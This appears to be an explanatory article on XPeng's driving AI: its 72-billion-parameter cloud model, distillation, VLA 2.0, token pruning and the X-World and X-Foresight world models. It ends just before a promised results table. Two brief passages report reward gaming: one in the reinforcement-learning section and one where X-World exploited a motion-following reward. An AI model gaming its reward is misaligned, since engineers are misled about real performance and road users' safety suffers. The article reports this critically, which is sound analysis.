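# XPeng's world foundation model and VLA driving models

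## What is XPeng's 72-billion-parameter model, and how is it meant to reach a car?

XPeng, a Chinese electric car maker founded in 2014 and based in Guangzhou, develops its own processor, the Turing chip, and its own driver-assistance software. In the second half of 2024, it began to build that software around a very large neural network that runs in a data centre. XPeng calls this network its world foundation model, sometimes translated as "world base model". It has 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that are set during training. The cars run much smaller networks, which XPeng plans to derive from the large one.

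XPeng's customers use the software at L2, the level of automation at which the driver must supervise at all times. The company is aiming for L4, at which a car drives itself within set conditions. The in-car networks are vision-language-action (VLA) models, in which a single network takes in camera images and instructions and outputs driving actions. It handles all of these as tokens, small units such as a piece of text or a patch of an image.

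XPeng's world foundation model outputs actions, such as gentle braking when there is a cyclist ahead. It differs from a world model, which predicts how the scene will change given what the car does. For the same cyclist, a world model would generate one future in which the car brakes and the cyclist pulls away, and another in which the car holds its speed and the gap closes. In April 2025, XPeng presented the two as separate systems, with the world model used to train the foundation model. At a conference in June 2026, however, XPENG (2026) described a single "Physical-World Foundation Model" that serves as both the driving model and the world model. The older, narrower sense of "world foundation model" still makes it easier to follow how the parts connect.

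Liu Xianming has run the project from early on. Liu earned a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2016, then worked at Facebook (now Meta) and at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, according to ChinaEVHome's *Xpeng AD Chief Out, World-Foundation-Model Lead Liu Xianming Takes Over* (2025). Liu joined XPeng in March 2024, according to TechNode's *Xpeng appoints AI chief Xianming Liu to lead autonomous driving division* (2025). Liu also led the AI team, and in October 2025 replaced Li Liyun as head of autonomous driving. In February 2026, XPeng reportedly merged that division with its in-car software division and put Liu in charge of the combined unit, according to TechNode's *XPeng reportedly merges autonomous driving and smart cockpit units* (2026), which cites unnamed sources.

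### The April 2025 disclosure

XPeng first described the model in public on April 14, 2025, at an event in Hong Kong. 青山 (2025), in *小鹏汽车启动720亿参数自驾基模研发 推动自动驾驶走向L3、L4*, for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, and Max, in *XPENG Launches 72B-Parameter Self-Driving Model, Validates Scaling Law for Autonomy*, for the trade site ChinaEVHome, give substantially the same account. The network's backbone is a large language model, which XPeng trains on driving data that includes camera video, navigation information and records of how people drove. The model is meant to interpret a scene, reason about it by chain of thought (working through intermediate steps before answering) and turn the conclusion into control signals such as steering and braking. Neither account identifies the language model XPeng started from or describes the network's internal layout.

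Li Liyun, then head of autonomous driving, said the same model would later serve all of XPeng's machines, including robots and flying cars. XPeng said the model was about 35 times the size of mainstream VLA models, which implies that those had around two billion parameters.

Much of this was still a plan. By April 2025 XPeng had trained several smaller versions and had put some of them in real cars fitted with extra computers, where, Max reported, they managed basic driving tasks. The 72-billion-parameter training run had only just begun, and so had work on reinforcement learning and on the world model. (Liu nonetheless included the 72-billion size among those at which the team had already seen larger models do better, which is hard to square with a run that had barely started.)

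It is not clear when the large model was ready, but autumn 2025 looks like a safer date than spring. In May 2025 the chief executive, He Xiaopeng, told investors that the cloud model "has achieved" 72 billion parameters, according to MarketBeat's *XPeng Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), which is in rough English. That autumn KrASIA's *China’s automakers race toward large AI models for assisted driving* described the model as still in development, with a release due the next month. On November 5 XPENG (2025) announced that it had deployed the model in the cloud.

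Some outlets, including Parameter, have put the model's size at 720 billion parameters, which is ten times too high. The Chinese figure is 720亿, and 亿 means one hundred million, so the correct number is 72 billion. Parameter's writer apparently kept the digits and read 亿 as "billion". The same article also applied the number to VLA 2.0, the second-generation model that runs in the car, which XPeng describes only as having "billions" of parameters.

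XPeng had promised more detail at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. On June 11, 2025, it gave a talk titled "Scaling up Autonomous Driving via Large Foundation Models" at the conference's Workshop on Autonomous Driving in Nashville. XPeng's release on the event, XPENG (2025), named no speaker and reported no architecture, experiment or result. CVPR's page for the *Workshop on Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists the organisers but not the speakers, and no slides or recording seem to be public. A year later, 钛媒体's *端到端之后，AI 智驾进入“造世界”阶段*, an article on a Chinese business-technology site, identified Liu as the presenter and the second-generation VLA model, then in development, as the subject. XPeng now describes the talk as the first showing of its framework for developing foundation models. The two descriptions are compatible, but neither includes details that an outsider could check.

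The 2025 release also announced the launch of the G7 car in China on the same day and gave two criteria for a computer fit for L3 automated driving. One was effective computing power of more than 2,000 TOPS (trillions of operations per second). The release doesn't connect these criteria to the content of the talk, so the April event remains the main source on the large model's design.

### The cloud model factory

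XPeng calls its production line the "cloud model factory". In the first stage, pre-training, the large model learns from recorded driving. As with imitation learning generally, a model that copies human drivers learns little about situations that are rare in the recordings, including dangerous ones.

Reinforcement learning comes next and is supposed to fill that gap. The model proposes actions, a scoring function rates them, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. XPeng's earlier driving systems relied on rules that engineers wrote by hand, and Max reported that the company turned those rules into rewards. For instance, a rule about keeping a minimum gap could become a penalty that grows as the gap shrinks. Reusing the rules is sensible because they hold years of judgement about safe driving. But the reward also misses whatever the rules left out, and a model may find ways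 to score well that the engineers didn't intend. XPeng showed a diagram of its reward design in Hong Kong, but the two accounts give neither the list of rules nor their weights. Reinforcement learning also needs surroundings that respond to the car's actions, which the world model is meant to supply.

The third stage is distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of the large "teacher". The factory then trains the in-car model further and installs it. 青山 lists pre-training the in-car model as a separate step, which suggests that the student does not learn everything from the teacher. XPeng also spoke of making different students for different cars.

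XPeng says the whole chain from cloud to car takes five days on average, but it did not explain what a cycle rebuilds. Training a network of this type takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. In 2026, XPeng gave a figure of four trillion tokens for one iteration of VLA 2.0. One pass of a 72-billion-parameter model over that much data needs about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. XPeng's cluster had a stated capacity of 10 EFLOPS in April 2025, or 10¹⁹ operations per second, so the pass would take two days at full speed and five days at 40% of it. A complete retraining in five days is therefore possible on paper, assuming that the 10 EFLOPS refer to the number format used in training, but it would occupy the entire cluster and leave no capacity for the other stages. It seems more likely that most cycles update an existing model.

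That cluster had over 10,000 GPUs, the processors that do the training, and XPeng called it the first of its size in the Chinese car industry. By November 2025, XPeng was reporting 30,000 cards. In an interview for Electrek's *Xpeng spends $500M/year on AI training to beat Tesla FSD* (2026), Liu confirmed that the company spends roughly 300 million RMB (about $41 million) a month on training. That is a large sum for a carmaker.

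It is less clear how well XPeng uses these machines. In April 2025 it said the cluster's "operating efficiency" was above 90% all year round, and it repeated the claim in May and November. In June 2026 it reported that "GPU hardware utilization" had risen from 40% to 90% over the twelve months ending in March. That period began at about the time of the first 90% claim, so the two statements can't both be true if "operating efficiency" and "GPU hardware utilization" mean the same thing.

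The 2026 figure of over 90% efficiency may mean only that nearly every GPU has a job assigned to it. Each GPU could still sit idle much of the time because video arrives slowly. This reading fits what Liu said in April 2025, that buying GPUs was not enough because access to data was also a bottleneck. Liu also said the team had raised data bandwidth during training 15-fold and overall training speed fivefold, but XPeng defined neither measure. The 2026 figure is unlikely to be the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into useful training, because large training runs usually score far below 90% on that stricter measure.

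In the same release, XPeng also reports that training efficiency rose that year by 1,010% per GPU, a factor of about 11, and by 4,360% per training job, a factor of about 45. Higher utilization accounts for only a factor of 2.25, so the rest of the per-GPU gain must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from better software or newer chips. The per-job figure is about four times the per-GPU figure, as would be expected if a single job now runs on four times as many GPUs. XPeng published no breakdown of these gains.

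### Why the large model stays in the cloud

According to KrASIA, what a car's chip can run is limited by its computing power, memory and bandwidth (the rate at which the chip can read its memory). Bandwidth may well be the tightest limit.

An ordinary network uses all its parameters to produce each output. A chip can hold only a small part of them close to its arithmetic units, so it has to read the rest from memory each time. If each parameter takes one byte and the car needs a new decision every 100 milliseconds, a 72-billion-parameter model requires reading 72 gigabytes ten times a second, or 720 GB/s. A model with seven billion parameters, the minimum KrASIA reported for XPeng's in-car model, requires 70 GB/s.

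These are minimum figures. Many models generate their output one token at a time and read all their parameters for each token. Liu told Electrek that controlling the steering wheel and pedals takes perhaps 10 or 20 tokens. Generating ten tokens in sequence every 100 milliseconds would require 700 GB/s for the small model and 7,200 GB/s for the large one. Engineers can reduce these figures by storing each parameter in half a byte or by generating all the action tokens in one pass, but the large model would still need about ten times as much bandwidth as the small one.

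A direct comparison would require the Turing chip's memory bandwidth, which KrASIA did not report. KrASIA did report computing power of about 700 TOPS and a maximum model size of 30 billion parameters. XPeng claimed the same maximum when it presented the chip in April 2025. By the company's own account, then, the 72-billion-parameter model is more than twice the size the chip can process, and the chip may be able to hold a 30-billion-parameter model without being able to run it at driving speed. XPeng also could not sensibly keep the large model in the data centre and send its commands over a mobile network, because a moving car cannot wait for a dropped connection to return.

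### Distillation, and what XPeng has disclosed of it

Ordinary training compares a model's output with one correct answer. In driving, the correct answer is usually what the human driver did at that moment. Distillation adds a second target, the teacher's full set of probabilities. The standard loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) goes back to work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2015:

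L = (1 − α) · CE(y, p) + α · τ² · KL(q_τ ‖ p_τ)

In the first term, y is the correct answer and p is the student's set of probabilities. The cross-entropy, CE, is large when the student gives the correct answer a low probability. In the second term, q_τ and p_τ are the teacher's and student's softened probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much they differ. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms, and the factor τ² keeps the second term from shrinking as the softening increases.

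A network gives each option a raw score z, then converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/τ), where τ is called the temperature. Raising τ softens the probabilities, which means it brings them closer together. If the teacher scores "keep lane" at 4, "slow down" at 3 and "change lane" at 0, the probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1% at τ = 1, and 57%, 35% and 8% at τ = 2. The order is the same, but at τ = 2 the student gets a clearer signal that slowing down was nearly as good as keeping lane and that changing lane was much worse. The recording would have shown only that the driver kept lane. This extra information about the other options is the main reason to expect a distilled model to outperform one of the same size that learned from recordings alone.

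XPeng has disclosed almost nothing about how it distils its model. He Xiaopeng told investors in May 2025 that the company makes its in-car models "via knowledge distillation and pruning", according to MarketBeat's transcript. Pruning means deleting parameters that contribute little. He did not specify the loss function, the temperature or the split between the teacher's outputs and recorded driving. The announcement of VLA 2.0 that November makes the teacher's share even harder to judge, because it described the in-car model as learning directly from unlabelled driving video, mentioned the 72-billion-parameter model separately and did not refer to distillation. XPeng does not appear to have published a comparison of two in-car models of the same size, one trained with the teacher and one without, which would be a useful test.

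In November 2026, XPeng introduced a new cloud teacher called WorldGPT. It trains on data from cars, boats, drones, humanoids and robots with one or two arms, and XPeng then distils a separate student for each kind of machine, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG's WorldGPT aims to unify six types of embodiments* (2026). The argument for a large teacher is now more specific than before. Recognising objects means discarding visual detail that predicting video needs to preserve, so a model that does both needs more capacity than any of the machines can carry. WorldGPT develops the April 2025 plan for one model across many machines, but it predicts video as well as actions, so it no longer fits the earlier distinction between foundation model and world model. It is unclear whether WorldGPT replaces the 72-billion-parameter model or grew out of it.

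XPeng presented a second system, TuringPAI, at about the same time. *登顶Waymo智驾榜单，12个SOTA* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI outlet 机器之心, describes how it works. XPeng built a general-purpose image encoder with 0.65 billion parameters that condenses the camera input into far fewer tokens. It used distillation to transfer the encoder's visual understanding to a light in-car VLA model. With a faster inference engine as well, the model plans a path 12 times a second on Nvidia's Orin-X, a chip already in many XPeng cars. Its main accuracy measures stay within 1.2% of those of a version that keeps all the tokens. XPeng plans to send the model to those cars as a software update.

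## How does VLA 2.0 turn camera images into driving?

VLA 2.0, XPeng's in-car model, drives from camera images alone. The cars also carry radar and ultrasonic sensors, but Liu told Electrek in June 2026 that only a separate emergency braking and steering system uses them. Unlike its predecessor, VLA 2.0 does not put the scene into words before it acts.

### From words to implicit tokens

XPeng's first-generation VLA model turned camera images into tokens, generated language-like tokens from them, and converted those into driving actions. On November 5, 2025, XPeng announced a "Vision-Implicit Token-Action" path that skips the middle step. Drivers can still give the car instructions in words, but the model outputs no language tokens while driving. Liu called them "a redundancy or a bottleneck".

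XPeng has not precisely defined its implicit tokens. Inside a language model, each token is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. To write a word, the model converts a vector into probabilities over a fixed vocabulary, picks one entry and feeds it back in as input. In the usual sense of the term, an implicit token is a vector that goes to the part of the network that produces the action without this conversion.

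Choosing a word discards information. One choice from a vocabulary of 150,000 entries carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 1,000 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 16,000. A network uses only part of that capacity, but it can store a cyclist's distance and closing speed in the vector, both of which the phrase "cyclist ahead on the right" omits.

Generating text also takes time, because a language model produces it one token at a time. A single Turing chip runs a general language model at a little over 20 tokens per second, according to Lei Tech. At that rate, a 40-token explanation takes almost two seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 27 metres. *FlashDrive* (2026), a study on speeding up driving VLA models, lists token generation as one of four sources of delay, along with processing the images, reading the input and refining the planned path.

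Liu also told Electrek that the cameras supply roughly two billion "visual tokens" a second. That is probably a count of pixels, since an image encoder usually packs hundreds of pixels into each token, and seven eight-megapixel cameras at 30 frames a second would produce 1.7 billion pixels. He is still right that the model takes in far more data than it puts out, and that producing a written description in between is extra work.

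*TuringPAI* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most concrete published example, a small version of VLA 2.0 called TuringPAI-Drive. An image encoder passes visual tokens to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, and a planning head outputs 72 points that trace the car's path over the next six seconds. The published timings cover one pass over the input and include no stage for writing text, so in this version at least, XPeng has removed the model's language output.

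### What XPeng gave up

In April 2025 XPeng presented step-by-step reasoning as a strength of its 72-billion-parameter cloud model, but VLA 2.0 gives engineers no written explanation of why a car braked. Wu and colleagues tried a partial substitute called integrated gradients, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the planned path. In their examples, the car ahead, a cyclist and a traffic light stand out. Such a map can show that the cyclist affected the path, but not whether the model predicted that the cyclist would swerve. Written explanations may not match the computation behind an action, however, so the lack of one is probably a smaller loss than it seems.

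A more serious worry is that language might improve the driving itself. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, rates chain-of-thought reasoning and broad world knowledge as particularly promising for rare or ambiguous scenes. *MindVLA-U1* (2026), a paper on another driving model, goes further, arguing that rare situations require a representation explicitly tied to language. KrASIA, by contrast, argued that driving depends mainly on spatial perception, and that language reasoning can take computing power away from it. Comparing the same model with and without the language step would help to settle this, but XPeng does not appear to have published such a comparison. Its foundation-model team has continued to work on the subject, publishing *XCoT-VLA*, on "executable chain-of-thought" for driving, in August 2026.

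The fullest account of the decision is *XPeng's AI-Driven Autonomous Vision* (lzwjava, 2026), an AI-generated summary of an interview with Liu. According to the summary, a small team quietly removed the language module from the first-generation model, retrained the model with more data on the largest cluster available, and saw a dramatic improvement after a few weeks. Liu then changed the architecture again in January, two months before the release. The summary dates the experiment to May 2024, but its dates are unreliable, since it places the August 2026 deadline of a bet between Liu and He two years too early.

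The late change fits what Liu said at a livestream on March 16, 2026, which Gasgoo's *Behind the 22 Questions* (2026) covered. Liu said journalists had driven the 13th branch of the model's second version, while customers would get the 28th branch of the fourth version. At the same event, He Xiaopeng said XPeng had spent 300 million yuan a month on VLA 2.0 for more than ten months, or over three billion yuan in all, and admitted that he was "terrified at the time."

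### Learning from video without labels

Older driving systems learn from images in which people have marked every car, lane and pedestrian. XPENG says VLA 2.0 can train directly on driving video without these annotations. The model learns to match the human driver's recorded path, which provides a target for every moment of video with almost no extra work. These targets include any mistakes the driver made.

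XPENG says the training data contain nearly 100 million clips, equal to the extreme situations a driver would meet in 65,000 years. If each clip lasted 30 seconds, the full set would run for about 95 years. The 65,000-year figure depends on an undisclosed estimate of how rare the situations are. The data for TuringPAI-Drive are easier to interpret, at 298,000 hours in 35 million clips, or about 31 seconds per clip.

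"Without annotation" applies only to the driving stage. Before training TuringPAI-Drive on those clips, Wu and colleagues trained its vision-language part on image captions, question-and-answer pairs, measured depths and the 3D positions of objects. It is unclear whether the full VLA 2.0 began with similar training, but it must have had some language training because it understands spoken instructions.

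### Fitting the model into a car

XPeng's Ultra cars have 2,250 TOPS of computing power. To use it, the company wrote a new compiler and software stack for the Turing chip. A compiler translates a neural network into instructions for a particular processor. For example, a good compiler merges neighbouring operations so that the chip does not have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back.

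XPeng also cuts the cost of processing the images. In a standard transformer every token attends to every other, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the work. *TuringViT* (2026) presents an image encoder that XPeng uses across its AI systems, in which five of every six attention layers use a cheaper form:

output = G · φ(Q) (φ(K)ᵀ φ(V)) / (N√d)

Here N is the number of tokens, Q, K and V are the query, key and value matrices, d is their width, φ is a simple function and G is a learned gate. Multiplying K by V first produces a small matrix whose size does not depend on N, so computation grows in proportion to N rather than N². This averaging can blur fine detail, so the model uses the gate and keeps standard attention in one layer in six.

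Another option is to discard some tokens. *FastDriveVLA*, an AAAI 2026 paper by Cao, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University and XPeng, is based on the observation that drivers watch the road and ignore the sky. The team defined the foreground as people, roads, vehicles, traffic signs and barriers, and used an existing segmentation tool to mark it in 241,000 images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset.

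They then trained ReconPruner, a small network of 0.07 billion parameters, to score each visual token. During training, a decoder has to reconstruct the foreground from only the high-scoring tokens. ReconPruner could do well on this task by scoring every token highly, so the decoder must also reconstruct the background from the low-scoring tokens. The two reconstruction errors count equally in the loss. After training, the driving model keeps only the highest-scoring tokens. ReconPruner works with any driving model that has the same image encoder, and neither needs retraining.

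The team tested the method on Impromptu-VLA, an open driving model, using 6,019 samples from nuScenes. The test was open-loop, meaning that it compared the planned path with a recording and the plan had no effect on what happened next.

| Visual tokens kept | Average path error (cm) | Collision rate (%) | Road-boundary crossings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,249 (all) | 31.83 | 0.24 | 2.80 |
| 2,436 | 31.80 | 0.26 | 2.77 |
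| 1,624 | 32.10 | 0.25 | 2.94 |
| 812 | 32.64 | 0.29 | 2.91 |

Keeping 812 tokens cuts the computation from 38.2 to 5.1 trillion operations, a factor of 7.5. The speedup is smaller. The model reads the input 3.7 times faster and generates each output token 1.3 times faster. Path error rises by 2.5% and the collision rate by about a fifth, though the collision figures are so low that a handful of samples can change them. CleanTechnica's report that planning accuracy did not fall at all is therefore slightly too generous. Cao and colleagues recommend discarding half the tokens rather than three-quarters.

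ReconPruner had a lower path error than four earlier pruning methods at every setting. It also had the lowest collision rate, except when a quarter of the tokens were discarded and one earlier method tied with it. Removing the background task raised the collision rate at half the tokens from 0.25% to 0.29%. But the team did not test VLA 2.0 or the Turing chip, and XPeng has not confirmed that its production cars use ReconPruner.

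### How large is the in-car model?

XPeng has never published the model's exact parameter count. In November 2025 it said the model had "billions" of parameters, and a month later NYU's abstract for a talk by Liu, *XPENG VLA2.0* (2025), described it as "billion-parameter-scale". The Chinese outlet 36Kr reported at least seven billion, in an article that KrASIA translated. CleanTechnica reported 30 billion, but that figure probably came from the maximum parameter count XPeng quotes for its Turing chip.

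XPeng's size comparisons are harder to follow because they use different baselines. Its April 2025 claim about its cloud model implied that mainstream VLA models had around two billion parameters. In November it compared VLA 2.0 with the "tens of millions" of parameters common in the industry's cars, which makes a seven-billion-parameter model look a hundred or more times larger. That baseline describes older kinds of driving network. KrASIA reported that XPeng's rival Li Auto already had a model with more than four billion parameters in its cars.

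On August 27, 2026, XPeng announced a version of VLA 2.0 with 3.5 times as many parameters as before. 闫 (2026), in *小鹏第二代VLA大模型重大升级*, reported that the new version is more than 15 times the size of mainstream VLA models, but Lei Tech's English article on the same event gives the figure as "over 1.5 times".

The factor is much more likely to be 15 than 1.5. If the earlier model had seven billion parameters, the new one, at 3.5 times the size, has about 24.5 billion. If mainstream models have two billion, a factor of 15 gives 30 billion and a factor of 1.5 gives only three billion. Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng Announces* had also put the original VLA 2.0 at ten times "mainstream solutions", so a model 3.5 times larger is unlikely to be only 1.5 times the mainstream. The smaller factor would make sense only if XPeng had begun comparing itself with its largest rivals. XPeng has not confirmed the 24.5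 billion figure, which is inferred from a press report and a ratio.

### The August 2026 version

The new version is larger and has a memory. XPeng calls the design Infini-VLA and says it retains the previous 30 seconds, so that, for example, a pedestrian who has disappeared behind a van can still affect the plan. XPeng has not explained how the memory stores those 30 seconds, but it must compress them heavily. Seven cameras at 12 frames a second, the rate TuringPAI-Drive uses, produce 2,520 images in that time, which would be about two million tokens even at 812 tokens per image.

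The earlier model took in camera images, computed and output an action before taking in new images. The new one uses streaming inference, in which these stages overlap. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a streaming system can generally reuse much of its previous computation, and FlashDrive exploits the same redundancy. XPeng claims a 300% improvement in response speed, which taken literally means four times as fast.

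The model also plans differently. Suppose a parked van blocks the lane and recorded drivers pass it on either side. A network trained to output one path with the smallest average error may aim between the two, straight at the van. According to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏汽车宣布进入主驾无人关键道路验证阶段，第二代VLA实现L2至L4能力贯通* (2026), XPeng now uses flow matching to generate several candidate paths. In its standard form, the method mixes a recorded path x₁ with random noise x₀:

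x_s = (1 − s)x₀ + s·x₁

The value of s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded path). The network takes the mixture and the scene as input and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the path. In the car, the model starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. Different starting noise can lead to different paths, one to the left of the van and one to the right.

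Reports differ slightly on what reinforcement learning does next, though both accounts could be true. 凤凰网科技 says it selects the more human-like path, while Lei Tech describes it as further training that makes the generated paths more natural. This version also adds X-Foresight, a world model that predicts the next six seconds.

The last big change is a mixture of transformers, or MoT. City streets, private compounds and parking require different skills, and training one network on all of them can improve one skill at the expense of another. MoT gives tasks their own transformer blocks but lets them exchange information through shared attention. It resembles a mixture of experts, in which a learned router distributes tokens among sub-networks and engineers have to keep the load even. Lei Tech reports that load balancing is less of a problem with MoT. MoT may also ease the memory bottleneck,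 because the chip doesn't have to read the parking blocks while the car is on a main road. XPeng has not disclosed how many parameters are active at once.

### Lite and TuringPAI

The full model runs only on Ultra and Ultra SE cars. For Max cars with a single Turing chip, XPeng made VLA 2.0 Lite by distilling the full model and compressing the visual tokens. On November 30, 2026, it introduced TuringPAI for older cars with two Nvidia Orin-X chips. Wu and colleagues identify TuringPAI-Drive as the Lite model, but the Turing and Orin-X cars may not run identical networks.

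TuringPAI-Drive is much smaller. Its vision-language part has 0.65 billion parameters, including only 0.156 billion in the image encoder. The encoder first condenses each 32-by-32-pixel area into one token, which produces a quarter of the usual number of tokens. A set of "latent queries" then combines information from four consecutive frames. The language model receives only these queries, which number about 0.3 times the tokens in a single frame, or roughly a thirteenth of the tokens in all four. Four frames at 12 per second span a quarter of a second, so Lite in this form lacks the full model's 30-second memory.

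Training included distillation, but the teacher Wu and colleagues name is a larger vision-language model built on TuringViT, not the 72-billion-parameter driving model. The finding that accuracy stays within 1.2% comes from a comparison with the same small model, not with the full VLA 2.0. In simulation, compressing the tokens raised the rate of collision failures only from 0.258% to 0.263%. This is good evidence that the compression does little harm, but it doesn't show how much driving ability is lost between the full VLA 2.0 and Lite.

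Speed comes partly from XPeng's own inference engine, XNRT, which does the large multiplications in eight-bit integers and keeps higher precision for sensitive steps. On one Orin-X chip, the vision-language part takes 70 milliseconds, compared with 257 to 344 milliseconds for the usable settings of Nvidia's TensorRT software. Sia (2026), in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips*, reported XPeng's claim of "up to a 40-fold improvement", but the paper's largest gain is 4.9-fold. The larger figure probably includes the switch to a smaller model, because 40 times 70 milliseconds is 2.8 seconds, and Sia notes that a conventional vision-language model needs several seconds on this chip.

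### Release, Volkswagen and the "open source" promise

XPeng planned to let selected users try VLA 2.0 by the end of December 2025 and to release it fully in the first quarter of 2026. The rollout began on March 19 with the P7, G7 and X9 Ultra, and other models were due to follow in April. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup with XOS 6.3.0* (2026) reports that XPeng fully released the August version on September 22, together with Lite for Turing-equipped Max cars. At the end of November, XPeng had yet to release the Orin-X version.

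Volkswagen is the first customer for VLA 2.0 outside XPeng and has also selected the Turing chip. It plans to deploy VLA 2.0 in 2027, and S&P Global's *Xpeng and Volkswagen partner for VLA 2.0 autonomous driving system debut* reports that the launch will be in China. Liu told Electrek that the technical work would be modest, since XPeng already updates more than 20 car models of its own. Gasgoo's *XPENG VLA, Can Also Generate Revenue* warns that XPeng's income from selling technology relies heavily on Volkswagen.

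When XPeng named Volkswagen in November 2025, it also promised that VLA 2.0 would be "open-sourced to global business partners". Open source normally means that anyone can download and modify the code. Electrek's *Xpeng AI Day* (2025) noted that the company used "open" and "open source" interchangeably and concluded that XPeng meant licensing. Events since support that reading. XPeng has published research papers, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have released VLA 2.0's code or weights to the public, and the FastDriveVLA paper contains no link to code.

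## What do XPeng's world models add?

A driving model trained only to copy people learns little from each moment of video, because seven cameras supply millions of pixels but the training target is a single short path. The recording also shows only the results of what the driver did. If the driver braked for a cyclist, it doesn't show what would have happened if the car had kept a steady speed.

World models can address each problem. A network trained to predict future images gets a target for every part of the picture, and the DriveVLA-W0 study found that this training also makes additional driving data more useful. A network that generates images for any chosen action can supply the outcomes missing from the recording.

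At CVPR in June 2026, Liu said that VLA 2.0 learns from human drivers how to act, while the world model learns how the scene changes after each action. XPENG listed three abilities that a good world model needs, and its research teams have built a system around each: X-World for controllable generation, X-Foresight for long-range forecasting and X-Mind for deliberate reasoning.

### X-World, a simulator made of video

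X-World fills the role of the simulator XPeng was planning in April 2025. Older simulators often rebuild a recorded street in 3D and let a virtual car drive through it. This works while the car stays near the recorded path, but a sharp lane change or a detour takes it to places the reconstruction doesn't cover.

*X-World* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates the video instead. It adapts Wan 2.2, an open video generator with five billion parameters, to produce matching views for seven cameras. The model takes in recent video and the car's intended motion, given as speed, curvature, roll and pitch. Engineers can also specify the lanes, the movements of other road users and, in words, the weather or time of day.

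The first training stage produced a model that generates a whole clip of 81 frames at once, in about 50 rounds of denoising. That does not suit a closed-loop test, in which the car's next action depends on what it has just seen. In the second stage, the team trained the model to generate short chunks in order, with four denoising rounds for each. They trained it on its own output rather than on real video, because otherwise small errors build up when the model has to continue from generated images alone. The paper shows a continuous run of 24 seconds.

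XPeng uses X-World to test driving models, run reinforcement learning and create training video, including Chinese recordings restyled to look like foreign streets. In one test, the car in the original recording waits behind a vehicle that turns out to be parked. The driving model goes round it instead, and X-World generates the views along the new path. In another, the team adds a cyclist who darts out from behind a black car, and the driving model stops in time.

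Zheng and colleagues published examples but no measurements. *X-World 1.6* (November 2026), a report on an improved version, gave the first measurements. XPeng's team compared the paths a driving model planned from generated video with those it planned from the corresponding real video. The average distance between the paths' end points was 20.9% smaller than with the first version. Reviewers also judged how well each version reproduced known driving failures. The new version did better in 19% of cases, about the same in 77.4% and worse in 3.6%.

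These results show progress, but not how accurate the simulator is. The team did not give the end-point distance in metres, so a reduction of a fifth could mean 8 metres instead of 10, or 80 centimetres instead of one metre. It also did not say what share of failures either version reproduces. It acknowledged that the model can forget parts of a scene that have been out of sight for a long time.

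Reinforcement learning needs a better simulator than testing does, because a driving model may learn tricks that work only in the generated world. X-World learned from recordings that contain few crashes, so it is probably least reliable in the dangerous situations where practice would be most valuable. The team had a related problem when it used reinforcement learning on X-World itself. When X-World was rewarded only for following the commanded motion, it exploited the reward, so the team added a second reward for picture quality. XPeng's road testers have noticed better driving after training in X-World 1.6, but the company has published no road-test figures.

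Generating video is also slow. Neighbouring chunks of driving video are much alike, so X-Cache, which XPENG (2026) announced in May, reuses a network block's previous result when the data entering the block have barely changed since the last chunk. It skipped 71% of blocks in XPeng's tests and made denoising up to 2.7 times as fast. With 12 simulations sharing a machine, X-World 1.6 skipped 45% of blocks, and total output rose by about 35%.

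That machine, which has four accelerator chips, still produces only 1.28 sets of seven images per second. At 12 frames per simulated second, it generates about two and a half hours of driving a day, or roughly 150 km at 60 km/h. In April 2026, XPENG (2026) reported daily simulated testing equivalent to 30 million km, across more than 500,000 scenarios. X-World would need almost 200,000 such machines to generate that distance. Producing frames in batches would reduce the number, but probably not to anywhere near the 30,000 cards XPeng reported in November 2025. Most of the distance must therefore come from simulation that needs less computation, or XPeng must be defining "equivalent" loosely.

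### X-Foresight, or learning by forecasting

X-World gives a driving model somewhere to practise. X-Foresight changes what the driving model itself has to learn. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *X-Foresight*, trained a network called the Large Drive Model to predict the car's actions, a top-down map of its surroundings and "camera tokens", which summarise what each camera will see. The training loss adds up the errors in all three:

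L = L_act + α · L_cam + β · L_bev

The terms cover the actions, the camera tokens and the bird's-eye-view (bev) map, and α and β set the weights of the last two.

X-Foresight trains on four frames a second, and a street hardly changes in a quarter of a second. If the network learned by predicting the next frame, as a language model learns by predicting the next word, it could score well by repeating the last frame with a slight shift. Predicting isolated frames further ahead would prevent this, but it would leave out the motion between them. For example, two frames taken three seconds apart don't show whether a car braked and then sped up again.

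Li and colleagues therefore predict one-second chunks of four frames per camera, which preserve the motion. Training starts with consecutive chunks, then gradually spaces them up to three seconds apart. The wider spacing extends the forecast without adding computation, and it requires the model to infer what happened between chunks. The model still predicts actions for the next moment, since a car needs continuous control.

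Most driving is uneventful, so the team also chose training moments by how hard the car was accelerating, braking or turning. Each candidate moment k gets a score:

w_k = Σ_W max_{t in W} (λ_x · |a_x(t)| + λ_y · |a_y(t)|)

Here a_x and a_y are the car's forward and sideways acceleration, and λ_x and λ_y are their weights. The formula takes the highest value in each of three time windows W, covering the recent past, the near future and a little later, and adds them together. The chance of choosing the moment is then:

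p_k = w_k^(1/τ) / Σ_j w_j^(1/τ)

If a moment of hard braking scores 4 and a moment of cruising scores 1, the braking is four times as likely to enter training at τ = 1 and 16 times as likely at τ = 0.5. The score depends only on how the recorded car moved, so a near miss that the driver never noticed would not raise it.

The dataset contains about 280,000 hours of driving in 34 million clips, which XPeng converted into 13.8 trillion tokens. City driving makes up 86.8% of the dataset. The table shows the main results. The collision rate is the share of frames that failed a collision check, and the safety and total scores are failure rates relative to the first row, so lower is better in every column.

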